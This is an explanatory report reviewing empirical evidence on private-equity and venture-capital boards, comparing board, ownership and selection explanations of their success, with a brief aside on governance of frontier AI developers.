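# Engaged boards in private-equity and venture-backed companies: the empirical evidence

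## How private-equity and venture investors own and govern companies

Private equity and venture capital are two ways of investing in companies whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange. A private-equity firm raises money from pension funds, insurers and other large investors, adds a large amount of borrowed money, buys whole companies and sells them some years later. Such a purchase is called a buyout, and the firm behind it is the sponsor. A venture capitalist buys minority stakes in young companies, in stages as they grow. Both usually take seats on the boards of the companies they hold, known as their portfolio companies. Admirers of these boards say that the investors spend more time there than the directors of listed companies do, know more about the business and step in sooner when something goes wrong. A board whose outside members work this way is called an engaged board. Economists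 have studied the effects of buyouts since the 1980s, and the findings matter to anyone who wants to copy these boards in companies with other owners.

### What a board may decide

Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, which applies to a large share of big American companies, a company's business runs "by or under the direction of" its board. In practice, directors leave daily work to the chief executive and make the large decisions themselves. These include long-term strategy and hiring and firing executives, according to the State of Delaware's guide *The Delaware Way*. Some major transactions, such as mergers, also need shareholders' consent. Courts rarely second-guess directors who act with care and have no conflict of interest.

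With some exceptions, holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove any or all directors without giving a reason. Someone with 60% of the voting shares can therefore change the board at will, without first having to persuade many other shareholders, as a 1% holder would. A company has concentrated ownership when one shareholder, or a few acting together, owns enough of the shares to control the board and to gain from watching it closely.

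Directors of large listed companies are part-timers. About 86% of directors at the 500 big American companies in the S&P 500 index are independent, meaning that they do not work for the company and have no business ties to it, according to the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart (2025). On the board of an investor-owned company, an independent director works for neither the company nor its investors. *2025 U.S. Board Index* (Anderson, Thornton and Daum, 2025) found that 59% of the directors who joined S&P 500 boards in 2025 had retired. Average director pay was $336,352, and the usual rule lets a director sit on three or four other listed boards. Directors of listed companies told Spencer Stuart (2024) that they spent 242 hours a year on the job, roughly six working weeks.

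Public-company directors get most of their information from the managers they oversee. *Board 3.0* (Gilson and Gordon 2020) describes a board that meets every two or three months, with management shaping the agenda and choosing the papers. The share price is the directors' main source of information from outside management. The paper uses JPMorgan Chase to illustrate the strain on such boards. Between 1976 and 2019, the bank's revenue grew from $1.8 billion to $115.6 billion and its staff from under 10,000 to about 257,000, while its board shrank from 24 people to 11 or 12. In 2012, the bank lost about $6.2 billion on one set of trades that it had at first justified as risk management. One bank's loss proves little about boards in general, but it is hard to see how a dozen part-time directors could have spotted the problem from the papers management gave them.

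### A buyout from fund to sale

Private-equity firms buy companies through funds. Strömberg and Thomann (2026) describe the usual terms in their research review, *Private Equity Ownership and Firm Performance*. The private-equity firm runs the fund as its general partner. The investors who supply nearly all the money are limited partners, and they have little say once they have committed it. The fund normally dissolves after ten years, though the limited partners can agree to extend it by two or three. The firm buys perhaps ten to fifteen companies in the first five or six years and must sell them all before the fund dissolves.

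The firm earns an annual management fee of around 2% and a share of the fund's profits, typically 20%, called carried interest. It collects carried interest only after the limited partners have earned a minimum return, often 8% a year. Kaplan and Strömberg (2009), in *Leveraged Buyouts and Private Equity*, give the example of a $2 billion fund. A 2% fee brings the firm $40 million a year for the first five years and less after that. If the fund's companies eventually sell for $6 billion, the profit is $4 billion and the carried interest is $800 million. Including fees, the firm earns up to $1.2 billion.

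Financial incentives explain much of how these directors behave. If better oversight adds $100 million to the value of a company that the fund wholly owns, the firm's partners keep $20 million of it once the fund has passed its minimum return. A director who holds $1 million of shares in a $10 billion listed company would gain $10,000 from the same increase in value.

Most buyout targets are already private companies. In Strömberg and Thomann's count of some 37,000 buyouts, 63% were of independent private companies. Only 4% took a listed company off the exchange, but those deals made up 27% of the total value. Debt typically covers about two thirds of the price, and the acquired company owes it, not the fund. This debt magnifies the fund's gains and losses. If a fund buys a company for $900 million with $600 million of debt and sells it for $1.2 billion, the fund doubles its own $300 million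 even though the company's value has risen by only a third. If the company instead loses a third of its value, the fund loses its whole investment.

The sponsor then rebuilds the board. According to Strömberg and Thomann, it typically has three people from the private-equity firm, one or two managers and two or three outsiders. Gilson and Gordon, who interviewed partners at leading firms, describe a somewhat smaller board, rarely more than six people. One or two members worked out the reasons for the purchase. One or two more are "operators" from the private-equity firm, who follow how managers carry out the plan and speak often with the chief executive and the executives one level below. The chief executive and an outsider who knows the industry fill the remaining seats. The operators set the agenda and assemble the information for it, with help from analysts at the private-equity firm who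 work from the company's own data. Board members who work for the private-equity firm are called sponsor directors.

A sponsor has more control than its number of board seats suggests, because its contracts also give it vetoes and list decisions that need its approval. Researchers who studied 1,065 British buyouts write in an undated post for the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI) that a sponsor can use these rights to block what it dislikes even when it has fewer directors than management does.

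Sponsor and management usually agree a plan around the time of the purchase, with targets for costs, prices, acquisitions and so on, and the company starts reporting against it in the first hundred days. One study that Kaplan and Strömberg cite found that a third of chief executives were gone within 100 days and two thirds within four years. *What Do Private Equity Firms Say They Do?* (2016), by Mukharlyamov and two co-authors, surveyed 79 private-equity investors and likewise found that sponsors regularly replace top managers, both before and after they invest. Managers who stay get a large stake, which they cannot cash in until the sponsor sells. In Kaplan and Strömberg's sample of 43 American buyouts, the median chief executive had 5.4% of the equity, and the management team as a whole had 16%.

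Strömberg and Thomann find that sponsors sell after a median of about six years. About half of first sales are to another company, usually one in a related business, and about a quarter are to another private-equity fund. About 6% are stock-exchange listings, and 8% of cases end in distress. A fund's limited life stops the firm from collecting fees on companies that no longer need it. But it also puts funds under time pressure, and those near the end of their term tend to get lower valuations when they sell to other funds.

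### Venture rounds, preferred shares and board seats

Venture funds have much the same partnership form, with carried interest and a limited life, but they hold a different kind of stake. A start-up raises money in rounds, often a year or two apart, and sells new shares each time, so the founders' percentage of the company shrinks.

Venture investors normally buy preferred shares, which carry rights that the founders' and employees' common shares lack. The most important is the right to be paid first when the company is sold. Suppose an investor pays $10 million for preferred shares equal to a quarter of the company. If the company later sells for $100 million, the investor converts to common shares and takes $25 million. If it sells for $12 million, the investor takes back the $10 million and everyone else divides $2 million. The investor may therefore reasonably want to accept a $12 million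 offer, while the founder may reasonably prefer to carry on in the hope of a better one.

Preferred shares also come with protective provisions, which let their holders veto certain steps, such as a sale of the company or a large investment, but not initiate them. Ewens and Malenko (2020), in *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, stress that an investor who wants to sell the company or replace its chief executive needs the board. This is why investors bargain for board seats. Delaware law allows a company's charter to give one class of shares the right to elect its own directors, and only that class can remove them without cause, so an investor with a fifth of the shares can hold a seat that the founder cannot take away.

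Ewens and Malenko reconstructed the boards of 7,780 American start-ups from 2002 to 2017, using regulatory filings and commercial databases. The average board had 4.5 members, of whom about two were venture investors, 1.7 were executives and 0.8 were independent directors. Control usually passed from executives to venture investors in stages. Executives held the majority in 47% of companies at the first round. After the second round, the most common arrangement, in 36% of companies, was a board where neither side had a majority and an independent director could break the tie. By the fourth round, venture investors controlled 62% of boards.

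Investor control of venture-backed boards has become less common over time. Among start-ups that first raised money in 2003, investors controlled 60% of boards after the second round. For the class of 2013, the figure was about 25%, and the share controlled by founders had almost doubled. Ewens and Malenko link the shift to a growing supply of capital, which gave founders more bargaining power. Investors therefore do not always control the boards of the companies they back, especially when they are competing to invest.

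### Did the investors change the company, or pick it well?

Every study of these boards has to account for the fact that investors choose their companies. If portfolio companies do better than others, their directors may have improved them, or the investors may have picked companies that were going to do well anyway.

Even if oversight causes the gains in private-equity-backed companies, it might achieve much less in a company that copies it but that no sponsor wanted to buy. Strömberg and Thomann estimate that private-equity money costs 7 to 10 percentage points a year more than money from the stock market, with 5 to 7 points going to fees and carried interest and 2 to 3 compensating limited partners because they cannot easily get out. A buyout therefore makes sense only where the sponsor expects gains large enough to cover that extra cost.

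In the British buyouts covered by the ECGI post, companies that appointed a new outside chair after the buyout had higher profits and faster growth relative to their industry. But sponsors appointed such chairs in only 39% of cases, and less often where either side already dominated the board. The chairs may have brought the growth, or sponsors who were already planning to expand may have looked for a chair.

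Studies of buyouts also suffer from missing data, because American private companies mostly do not publish accounts. Kaplan and Strömberg warn that many studies therefore rely on buyouts that had public debt or later listed their shares, and these may not resemble the rest. A 1994 study that they cite followed companies whose managers backed a buyout but whose board or shareholders rejected it, and found no improvement in operations afterwards. That counts against the idea that buyout targets would have improved anyway, although rejected targets may differ from accepted ones.

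Difference-in-differences, a standard research method, compares how companies affected by an event changed with how unaffected companies changed over the same period. It assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Ewens and Malenko used it to study the effect of Amazon's 2006 launch of rentable computing, which reduced the initial funding that some kinds of start-up needed. They found that investor control of the board became less likely in those start-ups relative to others.

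An instrumental variable is something that changes how involved investors are in a company and affects the company's results only through that involvement. For example, a new direct flight might make some companies easier for their investors to visit. If those companies then do better, the visits are probably the reason, because nobody chose which companies would become easier to visit based on their prospects. Both methods are reliable only if their assumptions hold, and those assumptions are usually hard to test.

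### Why the question comes up for AI companies

Gilson and Gordon propose that listed companies borrow from the private-equity model by adding better-paid, better-informed directors with their own staff, an idea they call Board 3.0. They had complex businesses such as banks in mind, but the same reasoning applies to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Their products change within months, judging the risks takes technical knowledge, and the people who run the tests work for management. A director who comes in every other month would depend on managers to pass on a worrying result.

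Directors seem uneasy about AI, at least in listed companies. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) covered about 600 directors of American listed companies, who named AI as the leading challenge to their boards' abilities. Yet only 27% rated specialised expertise very important in choosing the next director, compared with 81% for a good fit with the board's culture.

A private-equity firm gives the directors it appoints time and information, and also the backing of its votes. Those directors can credibly threaten to dismiss the chief executive because the firm has the votes to do it. The partners' pay depends on the price at which the firm sells the company, which is not a measure of whether the company's products are safe. More time and better information might help an AI developer's board, but if the developer's shares were widely held, even a diligent director would have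 no such votes to rely on.

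## Three explanations of why investor-led boards might work

People who admire private equity disagree about why its boards succeed. On the board view, directors create value through their time, information and working habits, which companies with other owners could copy. On the ownership view, the value comes from a large owner with a lot to gain and the votes to control the board, which only carries out what that owner wants. Critics doubt both explanations and hold the selection and transfer view, that much of the apparent gain comes from buying the right companies at the right price, from debt and tax, or from other people's losses.

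### The board view

In the 1950s and 1960s, most big American companies had what Gilson and Gordon call Board 1.0, an advisory board of executives, friends of the chief executive, and the company's own lawyers and bankers. The collapse of the railway company Penn Central exposed the weakness of these boards, because its directors had not understood the trouble the company was in. Companies then moved to Board 2.0, whose independent directors monitor management on the shareholders' behalf. Gilson and Gordon regard Board 2.0 as an experiment that has reached its limits.

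They call its directors "thinly informed," "underresourced" and "boundedly motivated." Directors are thinly informed because they rely on management, and underresourced because they have no staff to prepare a critical account of the business and because regulatory matters take up meeting time. One of the two attended a board retreat where the company's chief lawyer handed round a year's agendas with the regulatory items blocked out, which left very little time for strategy. Directors' motivation is limited because, although about half of their pay usually comes in shares, the total is modest and does not rise after a good year. Most are also near the end of a career or past it and could lose more in reputation than they could gain in money, so they tend to be cautious.

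Activist hedge funds have exposed this weakness. An activist buys shares in a company that has done badly, publishes a critique and asks the other shareholders to elect its candidates to the board. Management often replies that its strategy will pay off later and that it cannot reveal more without helping competitors. Sometimes that is true, but a thinly informed board cannot tell when managers are instead clinging to a failing plan. The pension funds and asset managers who hold most of the shares know this, so they see little reason to defer to the board.

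The board of a private-equity portfolio company is small, made up of sponsor staff, the chief executive and an industry outsider, and is meant to have the opposite qualities. The sponsor's people are typically in mid-career, and their money and promotion depend on this company. They may meet weekly when the business needs it, and the sponsor's senior staff and analysts together spend thousands of hours a year on the company. The board can also dismiss the chief executive and change the strategy.

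Gilson and Gordon acknowledge that early buyouts made much of their money by taking on debt, breaking up conglomerates and saving tax, rather than through their boards. But listed companies learned to pay out spare cash and sell unrelated divisions themselves, and competition eroded those gains. Because private equity kept growing, they infer that its boards are an important part of the reason. The inference is fairly weak, because Strömberg and Thomann trace the growth to institutions moving more of their money into private funds, and institutions might do that in the hope of high returns from any source.

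The proposed Board 3.0 would keep the existing directors for compliance work and add a few "3.0 directors", who would sit on a strategy review committee. An internal office of analysts would support them, and they could hire outside consultants. The new directors would be mid-career professionals, paid mainly in long-term shares at levels closer to those in private equity, and would serve limited terms so that they did not grow too close to management. Each company would decide whether the model was worth its cost. Management might adopt it voluntarily to win investors' trust, the board might ask for it, or an activist might demand it in a settlement. In a more ambitious variant, a private-equity firm would buy a stake in a listed company along with special shares that let it elect directors for a fixed period. The law firm Debevoise was sympathetic. Its *What Public Company Boards Can Learn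 from Private Equity* (2019) says that the limits on public boards make room for activists or, where none has arrived, lead to lower returns.

Acharya, Kehoe and Reyner (2008), in *Private Equity vs PLC Boards in the U.K*, interviewed 20 chairs and chief executives with experience of both private-equity and listed-company boards. Seven called ownership structure critical to a board's effectiveness, six called it important but not critical, and seven called it only somewhat helpful. If the 13 who did not call it critical are right, listed companies can copy much of what private-equity boards do. The study advises listed companies to spend more board time on strategy, shrink the board, expect more time from directors, inform them better, have them meet executives informally more often, and rethink directors' pay. The sample is small, and the interviews record opinions about boards, not results.

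### The ownership view

The economist Michael Jensen made the classic case for ownership in a 1989 article, "The Eclipse of the Public Corporation". He argued that managers of listed companies spend other people's money. A mature business may earn more cash than it can usefully invest, and managers who like running large companies will spend the surplus on expansion and acquisitions instead of returning it to shareholders. Scattered shareholders do little to stop them. Jensen concluded that the listed company had "outlived its usefulness in many sectors of the economy", as quoted in the economics magazine ProMarket.

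A buyout addresses this problem in three ways. Heavy debt commits the company to regular interest payments, which leaves managers little spare cash to waste. Managers also get a large stake. Jensen and Kevin Murphy calculated that a typical chief executive's wealth changed by only $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth. In the buyouts that Kaplan and Strömberg studied, the median chief executive held a 5.4% stake, which works out at $54 per $1,000. Finally, the sponsor holds most of the shares and controls the board.

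Jensen attributed less to the board's own work than Gilson and Gordon do. In testimony to Congress in February 1989, reprinted as *Active Investors, LBOs, and the Privatization of Bankruptcy* (2010), he said that buyout firms "substitute incentives provided by compensation and ownership plans for the direct monitoring" found in a corporate bureaucracy. Managers need less monitoring if they stand to make a fortune by running the company well and must make interest payments every quarter. Kaplan and Strömberg take a broader view, counting active boards among the things a sponsor changes, along with debt, management's stake and, more recently, industry expertise.

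A simple condition explains why a large owner bothers to watch at all. Suppose a shareholder owns a share *s* of a company, and oversight would raise the company's value by *G* at a cost of *c* in time, staff and advice. The shareholder pays the whole cost and receives only part of the gain, so on money alone the effort is worthwhile only if

*s × G > c*

If better oversight raised the value of a £1 billion company by 1%, or £10 million, a fund with 95% of the shares would gain £9.5 million. Acharya and colleagues found that the average non-executive director of a FTSE 100 company, one of the hundred largest on the London Stock Exchange, owned 0.01% of it in 2007. A director with a 0.01% stake would gain £1,000 from that improvement. The same condition also gives the smallest improvement that would repay a given effort, which the last column of the table shows for an effort costing £500,000.

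| Holder | Share of the company | Gain from a 1% improvement | Smallest improvement that repays £500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private-equity fund | 95% | £9.5 million | 0.05% |
| Investor in a listed company | 1% | £100,000 | 5% |
| Average FTSE 100 chair, 2007 | 0.04% | £4,000 | 125% |
| Average FTSE 100 non-executive, 2007 | 0.01% | £1,000 | 500% |

The shareholders as a group would benefit from any improvement worth more than £500,000. The investor with a 1% stake would pursue only improvements worth at least £50 million, and a non-executive thinking only of personal gain would pursue none.

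The example slightly overstates the fund's incentive. With management holding a typical 16%, the fund would have 84% and gain £8.4 million, and the individuals who do the work would receive about a fifth of that as carried interest. The example also understates the motivation of the non-executive, who receives a fee of just over £50,000 and may care about doing the job properly. But the fee is the same whether the director works hard or not.

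Board 3.0 tries to fix this with larger share grants. For a director to gain £100,000 from a 1% improvement in share value, the company would have to grant them £10 million of shares, though options worth less could produce the same gain.

Strömberg and Thomann add that the stock-market rules that make shares easy to sell also discourage close oversight. Investors buy listed shares partly because they can sell them at any time. Insider-trading law restricts trading by anyone who has confidential information, so institutions that want to stay free to trade avoid board seats. Rules that protect small shareholders also limit how far a large one can dictate pay, acquisitions or the choice of directors. A company cannot escape these limits by hiring better directors.

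Jensen expected buyout firms to replace listed companies in much of the economy, but they did not. The market for risky corporate debt crashed soon after his article appeared, and buyouts of listed companies nearly vanished by the early 1990s. A later review, *Eclipse of the Public Corporation or Eclipse of the Public Markets?*, finds that some of Jensen's predictions came true but other important ones did not. Strömberg and Thomann attribute the failed predictions to the high cost of private-equity money.

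Private-equity firms have also changed. Jensen admired small partnerships, and the seven that the 1989 article surveyed had an average of 13 investment professionals. By 2007 the buyout firm KKR had 139. According to *The Agency Costs of Multi-Product Private Equity Suites*, the industry has since evolved into complex global conglomerates, the kind of company Jensen wanted buyouts to break up, and Jensen's argument is overdue for reassessment. The conflict between managers and owners may now also arise between the private-equity firm and its limited partners, who have little say over the firm.

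### The selection and transfer view

A sponsor can make a great deal of money from a company that has not improved. Strömberg and Thomann set out the arithmetic that investors use:

*equity value = (price ÷ profit) × (profit ÷ sales) × sales − debt + cash*

Price here means the price of the whole company, including its debt, and profit means operating profit before interest, tax and depreciation. The fund's stake grows in value if sales rise, if the profit margin widens, if the company pays down debt, or if buyers pay more for each pound of profit. Suppose a company earns £100 million a year and a fund buys it for eight times that profit, £800 million, using £500 million of debt and £300 million of its own money. If the fund sells the company some years later for ten times profit, with profit and debt unchanged, the price is £1 billion and the fund's £300 million has become £500 million,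 even if the board did nothing to improve the company.

Kaplan and Strömberg accept that private-equity firms profit partly by buying companies cheaply. They cite studies of buyouts of listed companies after the 1980s that found only modest gains in operations but high returns to investors. Other evidence shows that private-equity firms pay lower premiums than listed companies do in cash acquisitions. Critics suspect that managers help by supporting a buyout that keeps them in their jobs instead of holding out for a better price. Kaplan and Strömberg are unpersuaded because buyouts of the 1980s fell short of the forecasts published at the time, which is not what one would expect if the buyers had private information that the companies were worth more.

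Tax savings are a clearer case of a gain that doesn't come from improving the company. Companies can deduct interest from their taxable profits, so the debt used in a buyout lowers the company's tax bill. Kaplan and Strömberg cite estimates that this saving was worth 4% to 40% of a company's value in the 1980s, depending on the assumptions, and consider 10% to 20% reasonable. They expect smaller savings in later deals because tax rates and debt levels fell. Even Gilson and Gordon call this gain "a transfer from the public fisc."

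The labour scholars Eileen Appelbaum and Rosemary Batt, who are among the best-known critics, argue in *Private Equity at Work* (2014) that sponsors put little of their own money at risk while loading companies with debt, leaving workers and creditors to bear much of the potential loss. In the $900 million buyout described earlier, the partners put in $6 million of their own money, 2% of the fund's $300 million. If the sale doubles the fund's money, their carried interest could reach $60 million. If the company fails, they lose the $6 million, the limited partners lose $294 million, and employees may lose their jobs.

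Other transfers do not appear in the accounts. Strömberg and Thomann cite a 1988 argument by Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers that buyouts can profit from breaking implicit contracts, the unwritten understandings between a company and the people who deal with it. A firm may pay older workers well because they accepted low wages when they were young. A new owner who cuts their pay raises profits only by taking what the workers had already earned. The legal article *Beyond the Berle and Means Paradigm* describes private-equity funds as maximising both "the creation and expropriation of value" for their investors.

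Sponsors may avoid causing harm because they need lenders, sellers and investors to deal with them again, and because the next buyer will closely examine a company they have stripped. Strömberg and Thomann therefore expect harm mainly where customers cannot judge quality or regulation is weak.

Fund returns alone don't show whether a buyout improved the company, because they also depend on the price the fund paid. When KKR bought the food and tobacco company RJR Nabisco, it paid the old shareholders a premium of about $10 billion, and its own investors then earned little. Morris and Phalippou (2020), in *Thirty years after Jensen's prediction*, were still asking whether private equity is a superior form of ownership.

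### What directors and lawyers said about Board 3.0

In May 2021 Columbia Law School and ECGI held an online conference on Gilson and Gordon's proposal. The published abstract, which lists Gilson and Gordon among its authors, reports a consensus among panellists who had sat on company boards that private-equity boards work at a higher level. That consensus is less clear in the transcript of the last session, published in the *Journal of Applied Corporate Finance*'s *Private Equity* issue (2021).

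Les Brun, lead director of the drug company Merck, thought many listed companies had already reached "board 2.75". But Brun agreed that activists arrive at board meetings far better prepared, because they spend heavily on consultants, accountants and lawyers. Gabrielle Sulzberger, who sat on the boards of Mastercard and Eli Lilly, rejected the charge that public directors are poorly informed or unmotivated. Sulzberger said public directors build trust with management over five or ten years, fear for their reputations and answer to more people than a private-equity director, whose job includes planning the sale of the company.

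Yvonne Hao, a private-equity partner, warned against idealising the private model. She had seen sponsor directors micromanage, answer emails during meetings, and skip meetings because the company had met its targets.

Stephen Fraidin, a takeover lawyer, pointed out that the boards of listed companies become well informed when they consider a merger, because they hire bankers and lawyers and question them. That suggests a company without a controlling owner can buy the information its board needs, at least for one decision.

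The law professor Edward Rock doubted how far this goes. The idea of giving outside directors a staff dates to at least 1972, when Arthur Goldberg, a former Supreme Court justice, made it a condition of joining the board of the airline TWA, which refused. The old objection is that a director with a staff becomes either an insider or a rival to the chief executive. Rock observed that nobody worries about this when Warren Buffett buys a big stake and joins a board, because his stake keeps him thinking like an investor.

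Rock's preferred model was the investment firm Trian, which in 2014 paid $1.05 billion for 2.5% of the bank BNY Mellon and later put a partner on the board. When another hedge fund demanded the chief executive's dismissal, Trian defended the bank's strategy and the challenge made no progress. A 1% rise in the bank's value would have earned Trian $10.5 million. The oversight condition depends on the stake's dollar value, so a small percentage of a very large company can satisfy it. But 2.5% of the votes cannot remove anyone, so Trian's influence depended on persuading other shareholders. Rock doubted that paying for consultants would turn an ordinary outside director into someone like Trian's partner, and said that few firms are like Trian.

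Gordon asked whether a fully engaged director might become too committed to the managers to dismiss them. Fraidin answered from experience, having once used detailed knowledge of a listed company to get its chief executive replaced. Gordon's main evidence that listed boards fall short was that activists often win. Gordon reasoned that big investors would side with a board if they believed its defence of its strategy.

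These people's first-hand knowledge of boards has some value as evidence. But most of them learned private equity's habits in companies that a sponsor controlled, so it is hard to tell from their experience whether the habits or the sponsor's control helped.

### Where the views predict different things

Buyouts bring an engaged board, a controlling owner and heavy debt all at once, so the most informative cases are those where one comes without the others, such as a listed company that gives its directors more time and staff, or a start-up whose investors hold only a minority. Each explanation can also be partly right. The answers below show what to expect if each were the main explanation.

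| Question | Board view | Ownership view | Selection and transfer view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a listed company with scattered shareholders do better if its directors get more time, staff and information? | Yes | Not much, because no director has enough to gain or the votes to act | Not much, because oversight was never the main source of profit |
| Among buyouts with similar stakes and debt, do those with more active boards do better? | Yes | Only slightly | Only because sponsors work harder on the more promising companies |
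| If chance makes it easier for investors to get involved, does the company improve? | Yes | Yes, where they have a large stake | No |
| Do companies improve after these boards replace the chief executive? | Yes, because the directors know what is going wrong | Yes, mainly where one holder has the votes to act early | No more than they would have anyway |
| What happens once the sponsor has sold to scattered shareholders? | The gains last if the board keeps its habits | The gains fade | There was little real gain to lose, and hidden costs may surface |
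| Who pays for the sponsor's profit? | Nobody, since better decisions create it | Nobody, since less waste creates it | Earlier shareholders, taxpayers, workers or customers |

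## Time, information and operational involvement on these boards

The board view depends on private-equity and venture directors behaving differently from the directors of listed companies. If they spent no more time on a company and knew no more about it, their habits could hardly explain its success. Evidence that they work harder is less decisive, because the ownership view also predicts this, and the gains could still have come from debt or a low purchase price.

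### Days spent on the company

Acharya and colleagues interviewed 20 chairs and chief executives who had experience of both private-equity and public-company boards from the previous five years. The interviewees' private-equity companies were typically worth more than £500 million. The researchers also analysed the 2007 annual reports of the FTSE 100, studied ten of those companies' boards closely with help from their company secretaries, and gathered basic facts about 66 British buyouts by 12 leading private-equity firms.

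According to the interviewees, a non-executive director (one who does not manage the company) spent 54 days a year on a private-equity company and 19 on a listed one. Board and committee meetings took almost the same time in both. Directors spent nearly all the extra days on site visits, phone calls, emails and unscheduled meetings with managers.

| Days a year | Formal meetings | Informal contact | Total |
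|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executive, private-equity company | 17 | 37 | 54 |
| Non-executive, listed company | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| Non-executive, FTSE 100 case studies | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Chair, private-equity company | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Chair, listed company | 31 | 59 | 90 |
| Chair, FTSE 100 case studies | 40 | 97 | 137 |

Chairs of listed companies, by contrast, gave more days than chairs of private-equity companies, and about two thirds of their time was also informal. A listed company therefore usually has one closely involved outside director, and the gap with private-equity boards is among the others. Pay may explain part of this gap. FTSE 100 chairs earned £335,000 on average for about 137 days, or roughly £2,400 a day. An ordinary non-executive's basic fee of £50,000 for 25 days is about £2,000 a day. On these figures, listed companies got time roughly in proportion to what they paid, which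 is weak evidence that higher fees could get them more.

Because private-equity boards are smaller, the gap in time spent is narrower between whole boards than between individual directors. A private-equity board had around five non-executives, against seven on the listed boards that the interviewees described. Together, the non-executives spent about 270 days a year on the private-equity board and 133 on the listed one. Private-equity directors put in extra days in the first months after the purchase and again before the sale, whereas directors of listed companies did so mostly when a takeover bid or a crisis forced them to.

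The well-known figure of 54 days is uncertain. The ten case studies give a rough check on the listed-company number, but the private-equity number has no similar check. It rests on the memories of 20 people, many of whom must have been estimating how their colleagues spent their time. It also looks high for a sponsor's own partners. At that rate, four board seats would fill nearly all of a 230-day working year, leaving little time to look for new companies to buy. The figure may still be right for partners with two or three seats, or for the busiest years of a deal. If the true number were half as large, private-equity directors would still spend more than 19 days, but roughly the same time as FTSE 100 directors.

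Two of the three authors also had a commercial interest in the subject. Conor Kehoe founded the European private-equity practice of the consultancy McKinsey and had advised private-equity firms. Michael Reyner was a partner in a firm that recruits directors and advises boards. The study urges listed companies to rethink their boards, and such firms sell help with doing so. McKinsey itself warns in *The voice of experience*, its short account of the interviews, that the results are not comprehensive and do not reflect the full variety of boards.

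Later surveys suggest that listed boards have since closed some of the gap. Listed-company directors reported 242 hours a year to Spencer Stuart in 2024, or about 30 days, and 70% of all the directors in that survey said their hours had risen. In *Time Commitment*, an undated survey by the recruitment firm Egon Zehnder, most respondents put a directorship at 20 to 40 days a year and a chair's job at 40 to 60. These surveys asked different people in different ways, so the trend is only suggestive.

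Directors of private companies reported just 148 hours to Spencer Stuart, or about 18 days, a figure that had hardly changed. This group probably includes family firms and others without an outside investor, so the figure isn't direct evidence about private-equity boards. It does suggest that being unlisted is not enough to make directors work harder. Private companies may now be asking more of their directors. Compensation Advisory Partners' *Private Company Board Compensation and Governance Survey* (2025) reports heavier demands on directors' time and a 25% rise in their median pay in one year. The consultancy attributes the rise to extra responsibilities, competition for good candidates and inflation, though a rise that large may also reflect a different mix of respondents.

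### Where the information comes from

A sponsor's directors start learning about a company before the sponsor buys it. During due diligence, the investigation that precedes a purchase, the buyer has to study the business closely and write a plan for it. The non-executives join the board at about the same time, so they also start from the same plan. Directors of listed companies arrive one at a time. S&P 500 boards appoint an average of 0.8 new independent directors a year, according to Anderson and colleagues, and at that pace a board with ten would take about twelve years to replace them all.

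Acharya and colleagues put the usual induction for new directors of listed companies at one or two days and thought five to ten would be reasonable. Only a third of their interviewees rated the induction they had received at a listed company as high quality, compared with 90% for private-equity companies.

By the end of the first hundred days, the plan that the sponsor and managers agreed on has become a list of specific projects, each with a measure and a deadline. The board then tracks those measures all year and picks one or two topics to examine in depth at each meeting. On the ten FTSE 100 boards, routine or planned items took up more than 70% of meeting time, and formal presentations typically took up more than half. Discussion of business performance, which dominated private-equity meetings, took up an estimated 20% of the time on listed boards.

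Private-equity boards pay particular attention to cash. They have good reason to, since a company with heavy buyout debt can run out of cash while still reporting a profit. If it ships £5 million of goods in December and the customer pays in June, December's profit looks healthy, but the company has not yet received the money it needs for January's wages and interest. In the interviewees' experience, listed boards looked more at quarterly profit and at whether the company would meet the stock market's expectations.

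Gilson and Gordon estimate that a sponsor's senior people and analysts together spend thousands of hours a year on each company. Ten independent directors of an American listed company, at 242 hours each, also spend about 2,400 hours a year between them, so the difference in total time is smaller than it sounds. But the directors largely read the same papers and sit through the same meetings, while a sponsor's staff can divide up the work and pursue questions that management did not raise. Gilson and Gordon relied on interviews and earlier research, not time records, so their estimate is accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

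Informal contact affects what managers are willing to say. The interviewees reported that executives of listed companies often see the board as a threat and try to keep it at a distance, while the non-executives wonder whether they are hearing the whole story. They described executives of private-equity companies as more open and readier to ask for help. Directors who talk to managers every week can also make decisions between meetings.

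A listed company could copy several of these practices without changing its owners, and the Board 3.0 proposal already includes the analysts. Due diligence is harder to copy, because sellers open their books to buyers in the hope of a lucrative sale. Ownership may also partly explain why managers are so open. Executives who hold a large stake alongside the sponsor have a strong reason to tell its directors about problems early, and they know those directors can replace them.

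### What the interviewees thought the boards achieved

On a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (world class), the interviewees gave private-equity boards an average of 4.6 for overall effectiveness and listed boards 3.5. Fifteen of the 20 said that private-equity boards clearly added more value, and none preferred listed boards. The gap was wider for managing performance, where private-equity boards scored 4.8 and listed boards 3.1.

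Almost all of them also described the private-equity board as leading the work on strategy, often from ideas that came out of due diligence, with managers carrying out the plan. None said that of a listed board. Fourteen said that their listed boards went along with management and tried to shape its proposals, and six said that the board simply followed. When asked about boards' main priorities, 90% included value creation for private-equity boards and 25% included it for listed boards.

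Listed boards scored higher than private-equity boards in two areas: developing managers (4.1 against 3.8) and, by a small margin, governance and risk. Private-equity boards concentrated on the chief executive and finance chief and gave little thought to their successors or to the managers below them. Owners who plan to sell within a few years have little reason to train executives for the long term. One interviewee called private-equity boards' interest in management development "frustratingly narrow".

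Several things could have biased the scores. Some interviewees probably held a stake and made a good deal of money when the private-equity company was sold, and people tend to think well of a board on which they prospered. The buyouts in the study were also done by leading firms before the financial crisis. The sample was small, and the number of replies must have varied between questions. Interviewees described 100% of private-equity boards and 46% of listed boards as fully aligned with their managers, but 20 single answers cannot produce 46%. The direction of the answers still seems credible, because all 20 interviewees had seen both kinds of board and none rated listed boards higher overall.

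### Who sits on the board after a buyout

Public records give firmer evidence of who the directors are. In *CEO Turnover in LBOs*, Cornelli and Karakaş traced the boards of 88 British listed companies that private-equity firms took private between 1998 and 2003. They followed each company from two or three years before the deal until the sponsor sold it or until 2009, whichever came first. After a buyout, a company usually sits inside several layers of shell companies, each with its own board, and some of those boards exist only for tax or other formal purposes. Cornelli and Karakaş therefore reconstructed the layers for each company and looked for the board that actually oversaw the business.

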